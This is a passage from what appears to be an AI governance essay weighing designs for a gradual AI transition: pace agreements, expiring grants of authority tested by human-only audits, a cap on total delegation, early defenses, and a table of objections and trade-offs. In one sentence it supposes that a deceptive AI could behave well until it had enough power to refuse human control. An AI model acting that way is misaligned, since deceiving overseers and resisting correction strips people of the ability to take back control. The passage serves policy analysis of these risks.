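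Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. This is a serious problem for any agreement on pace, because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too. Zvi also complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely, or whether he would support a pause that included every country.

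Even a well-enforced slowdown helps only if people use the time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports limits on capabilities but rejects the idea that safety researchers should abandon technical work to campaign for them.

### Limits on authority and early defenses

Slower AI development would do little to prevent piecemeal delegation, because companies and governments could keep handing decisions to the AI they already have. They would also need limits on how much authority they give it.

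A government could give AI authority over a task for three years, after which the permission would lapse unless officials renewed it. This would protect people only if they could still do the task themselves. The tax authority in Section 7 could test this by having human auditors work without AI for one week a year. The test would interrupt about 2 percent of the year's automated work, and a failure would warn officials that they were losing the ability to take back control. But renewal could become as routine as approving requests in Claude Code. A deceptive AI could also behave well until it had enough power to refuse.

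A limit on total delegation would catch losses that each look small. In Section 7, each step removed 4 percent of the influence people still had. If the law also required that people keep at least 60 percent of their original influence, regulators could approve 12 such steps but not a thirteenth. Nobody yet knows how to measure influence this precisely. Agencies might also rush to automate before others used up the allowance.

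Governments can spend on defenses early without guessing how fast AI will develop, because better hospital backups and more capacity to make vaccines would help in a fast transition, a slow one or after a failed pause. Altman said on a podcast in July that the industry might have to slow down so that society could "harden" itself against new AI capabilities (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), but governments can begin without waiting for a slowdown. Such defenses would be less useful against a misaligned superintelligence, and companies might treat them as a reason to release stronger models sooner.

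The table matches each objection to a gradual transition with a design that would ease it.

| Objection | Design that eases it | Risk that the design worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Risk accumulates while the transition lasts | Rapid progress with short stages | People have less time to find and correct faults |
| More developers join the race | Licenses for only a few projects | One failure does more damage, and a coup is easier |
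| Dangerous capabilities spread | Later open-weight releases and early spending on defenses | A few developers keep powerful capabilities to themselves for longer |
| Rival powers have more occasions for war | Mutual inspections and an agreed limit on pace | A country learns that it is falling behind, or accuses another of cheating |
| People give up control in small steps | Temporary grants of authority and a limit on total delegation | Careful companies and countries lose ground to careless ones |
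| People fail to learn from each stage | Openness about capabilities and accidents | Developers see how close their rivals are and race harder |

A government could offset some of these drawbacks by combining designs. For example, it could license three developers, require all of them to admit outside evaluators, and buy its own AI from more than one of them. There would be fewer competitors than in an open race, and a coup would be harder than with a single project. But if the government licensed only one developer and kept the project secret for national security, a coup would be easier to prepare, and rival countries would have more reason to attack.
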